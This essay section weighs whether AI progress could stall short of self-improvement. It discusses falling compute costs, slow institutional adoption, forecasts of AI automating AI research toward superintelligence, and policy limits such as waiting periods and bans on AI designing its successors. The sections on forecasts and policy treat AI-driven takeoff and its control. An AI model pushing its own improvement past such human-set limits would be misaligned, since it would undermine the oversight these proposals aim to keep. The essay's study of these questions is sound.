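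AI has already passed the level at which it stalls in the OECD's and CFG's scenarios, and part of what GO-Science describes in its slowdown, but it could still stall at a higher level. None of these scenarios quite matches the argument's conclusion, because progress slows before AI becomes nearly general. The closest matches are scenarios in which progress continues. In the OECD's version, AI completes many month-long professional tasks in 2030 but still lacks continual learning and needs people to set its direction. In GO-Science's "Augmented Growth", it can do most of the work of a remote employee. The argument's conclusion would be a world like one of these in which progress then stopped. A government that prepared only for the published stall scenarios would underestimate what AI could do during a stall.

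### Falling costs during a stall

Even if the best systems stopped improving, the work they can already do would probably keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues call the result "Cognitive Industrialization". They expect much cognitive work to become a commodity sold by interchangeable suppliers, as goods did when factories replaced workshops.

Their estimate that costs fall at least fourfold a year includes only better hardware and more efficient algorithms. It doesn't require better frontier models or more spending on chips, but the algorithms do need further research to keep improving. The last column shows what would happen if they stopped improving and only hardware got better, at 1.5-fold a year.

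| Years from now | Cost of a $1 billion job, falling fourfold a year | Cost if only hardware improves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $244,000 | $88 million |
| 8 | $15,000 | $39 million |
| 10 | $950 | $17 million |

If costs fall fourfold a year, an AI project that costs $4 million today, roughly the scale of the Navier–Stokes proof, would cost about $1,000 in six years, and any university department could afford dozens. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen faster than that since 2023, by 5 to 13 times a year in the studies that Genewein and colleagues cite, though part of that drop comes from competition between suppliers.

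Costs might fall less than this for the work that matters most. Genewein and colleagues note that a large share of useful work may need bigger models, and that developers may use much of the new computing power for research rather than serving customers. In cybersecurity, cheaper AI also helps attackers, so defenders may have to buy more of it.

Cheaper attempts can also produce new results without a better model. Suppose an AI solves a kind of problem once in 1,000 independent tries, and a program can recognise the solution. If the price of a try fell fourfold every year, then after six years the money that buys one try today would buy 4,096, and the chance of at least one success would rise from 0.1% to about 98%. AI could therefore keep producing new proofs and better-tested software during a stall. Cheaper attempts would help much less with open-ended work, where people have to judge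 each one.

### Slow institutions and fast laboratories

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects more than capability will. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly rather than stall, and they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

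If they are right, falling prices can have only a limited effect. Suppose a hospital would spend $1 million to introduce an AI system, and $100,000 of that is for computing. Free computing would cut the bill by only 10%, because most of the money goes on training staff, changing procedures and satisfying regulators. Those costs would fall slowly during a stall, as organisations copied what had worked elsewhere. An economy could easily spend ten years adopting AI that had stopped improving.

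AI laboratories face far fewer of these obstacles. They can start using a new model as soon as they have trained it, and their staff know how it works. So slow institutions explain why AI takes years to change hospitals and schools, but they are a poor reason to expect AI to take over AI research slowly.

This is a problem for the argument's conclusion, which describes a period that begins when nearly general systems are in wide use and ends when AI drives its own improvement. If most organisations took until 2033 to adopt such systems and laboratories automated their research in 2029, there would be no such period. It could be long only if the wider economy adopted these systems quickly and laboratories automated their research slowly, but laboratories have fewer barriers to adoption.

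### Forecasts of the end date

Tom Davidson's 2023 model was an early attempt to estimate how long partial automation of AI research would last. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson split research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, then estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. For example, if the gap were 10,000-fold and effective compute grew tenfold a year, closing it would take four years, or less if AI sped up research along the way. With Davidson's settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with newer data the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

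The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, separates coding from research taste. Its model has several milestones, including these:

- An Automated Coder can replace all of a leading AI company's programmers.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher has the research taste of the best human researcher and can do all of the company's AI research.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best experts at virtually every cognitive task.

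The time between an Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher closely resembles the period the argument describes, because AI would do the engineering while people still supplied the research taste. In some of the group's simulations, the acceleration fades, and AI needs more computing power to reach superintelligence. In the median case, if only research taste improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. If the first doubling took six months, the tenth would take about two and a half years, so the slowdown would be gradual.

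In December 2025, one of the group's forecasters, Eli Lifland, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within a year and 60% within three years, which left a 40% chance of a longer wait. Another forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought the most plausible gaps in current designs were continual learning and learning from few examples. But he doubted that AI needed either one to speed up research dramatically, because companies could pool lessons from many agents and update the weights regularly.

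The group's forecast dates have changed a lot. At the end of 2025, it used a better model of how AI speeds up research, which moved its estimate for full coding automation three to five years later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways to estimate that date, one from company revenue and one from how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo guessed that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The extra speed had to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. All three methods gave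 similar dates, which Kokotajlo found reassuring, though he had chosen the settings for each.

METR's November report on Anthropic changed the forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. A straight-line projection of recent gains in research taste gives July or September 2027, while a projection of staff's own productivity estimates gives mid-2028. If these dates are right, the long period of wide use without self-improvement that the argument describes either has about a year left or has hardly begun.

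There are good reasons not to rely on the new dates. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's figures imply. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no strong conclusion. Their new forecast also depends most on an estimate for a single company, which is based mainly on well-specified tasks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns against overreacting to the report. But he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

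Earlier in the year, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gave a later date and showed how sensitive such forecasts are to their assumptions. Changing one setting in the AI Futures model, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier than the last, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Under METR's simpler model, the period could last another five or six years, and people would still do 1% of the research at the end.

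Research taste is the weakest part of all these forecasts because there is so little data on it. According to the AI Futures Project, early results from P-Zero Research suggest that Claude Opus 5 matches experts' research taste on verifiable tasks. If that holds up, premise 3 is somewhat weaker, but the tasks leave out research choices whose value nobody can check quickly.

Surveys of AI researchers give much later dates. Sarma and colleagues report a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. But the survey question was when every occupation could be automated, which should follow quickly once machines are better at every task. Much of the 69-year gap therefore probably comes from the wording. The survey also dates from 2023, long before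 AI's recent mathematical results.

As a more practical test, Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise the assumptions behind long timelines if AI comes to do more than half of AI research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research in August, about half that threshold.

### One missing idea or several

The length of a stall depends mostly on how many new ideas it takes to end it. Suppose researchers have to find the missing ideas one after another, with a 20% chance each year of finding the next one. The table also shows what happens if AI makes the search 1.7 times faster, the speedup that METR's figures imply for Anthropic's overall progress.

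| Ideas needed | Average wait without AI's help | Chance of more than 10 years | Average wait with AI's help | Chance of more than 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5 years | 11% | 3.2 years | 2% |
| Three | 15 years | 68% | 9.5 years | 34% |

The 20% is only an example, but the pattern holds for other values. A decade-long stall is unlikely if AI lacks one idea, such as a good method for continual learning, but quite plausible if it lacks several and researchers can recognise each one only after finding the one before. Ilya Sutskever's guess that human-like learning was 5 to 20 years away is consistent with either case.

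Falling costs would let more AI research assistants join the search. If costs fell fourfold each year, the money that runs 1,000 assistants today would run 64,000 in three years. Under the bottleneck formula, though, the extra assistants would help less wherever testing an idea takes an expensive training run or a senior researcher's judgement.

Revenue could shorten or prolong a stall. A nearly general system in wide use would bring in enormous revenue, and its owner would have a strong reason to spend some of it on developing the missing ability. But the AI Futures Project observes that revenue has so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a stall, companies would lose the growth that comes with better capabilities and have to rely on new customers and uses.

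AI developers might also lose their profits to competitors. In Cognitive Industrialization, AI becomes cheap because suppliers are interchangeable, which helps customers but hurts any company that has to pay for risky research. In GO-Science's Open Frontier, businesses switch to cheaper models that anyone can download, the leading developers lose value, and their fall sets off a wider market correction in 2028. In Slow Burn, the leading companies respond to a similar crash by shifting effort from new software to products. A stall could then prolong itself, because disappointed investors would pay for fewer of the experiments that might end it.

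Such a stall could end suddenly. Chips would keep improving, and companies would keep building data centres to serve their customers. When someone found the missing idea, developers could immediately apply it to far more computing power than they have today. For this reason, Kokotajlo suspects that the later full automation arrives, the faster progress will be afterwards. GO-Science warns that a slow decade could leave institutions unprepared for a late breakthrough. A plan that assumed the stall was permanent would then do badly, even if the stall had lasted ten years.

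### Choosing not to let AI improve itself

Nearly general systems could also spend years in wide use without improving themselves because people decided against it, through laws or agreements between companies. The four premises could all be false in that world, and AI would be able to drive its own improvement if it were allowed to.

Published scenarios sometimes merge the two situations. Hobbs and colleagues list deliberate policy as a possible cause of their stall, alongside technical limits and falling investment. The AI Futures Project separates them. Since August 2026, it has based its dates on the assumption that developers go as fast as the technology allows. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow down because they think nobody yet knows how to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe.

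Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposes a general pause and has proposed much milder measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block dangerous training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

A wait of that length would slow the loop without stopping it. If a company produced a much stronger model every six months, the wait would stretch each cycle to eight or nine months, and progress would run at two-thirds to three-quarters of its former pace. The effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. Only a far stricter rule, such as a lasting ban on using AI to design its successors, would produce a period close to the one predicted. Companies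 in every leading country would have to obey it, since any company that didn't could pull ahead quickly.

A strict rule and a technical stall could look much the same from outside, with benchmark scores flat while sales kept growing. In a stall, companies would spend heavily on new training runs that brought little improvement, whereas under a rule they would hold back runs they expected to succeed. Progress could resume within months if the rule lapsed. A government would need inspectors with access to unreleased models and records of computing use to tell the two situations apart.
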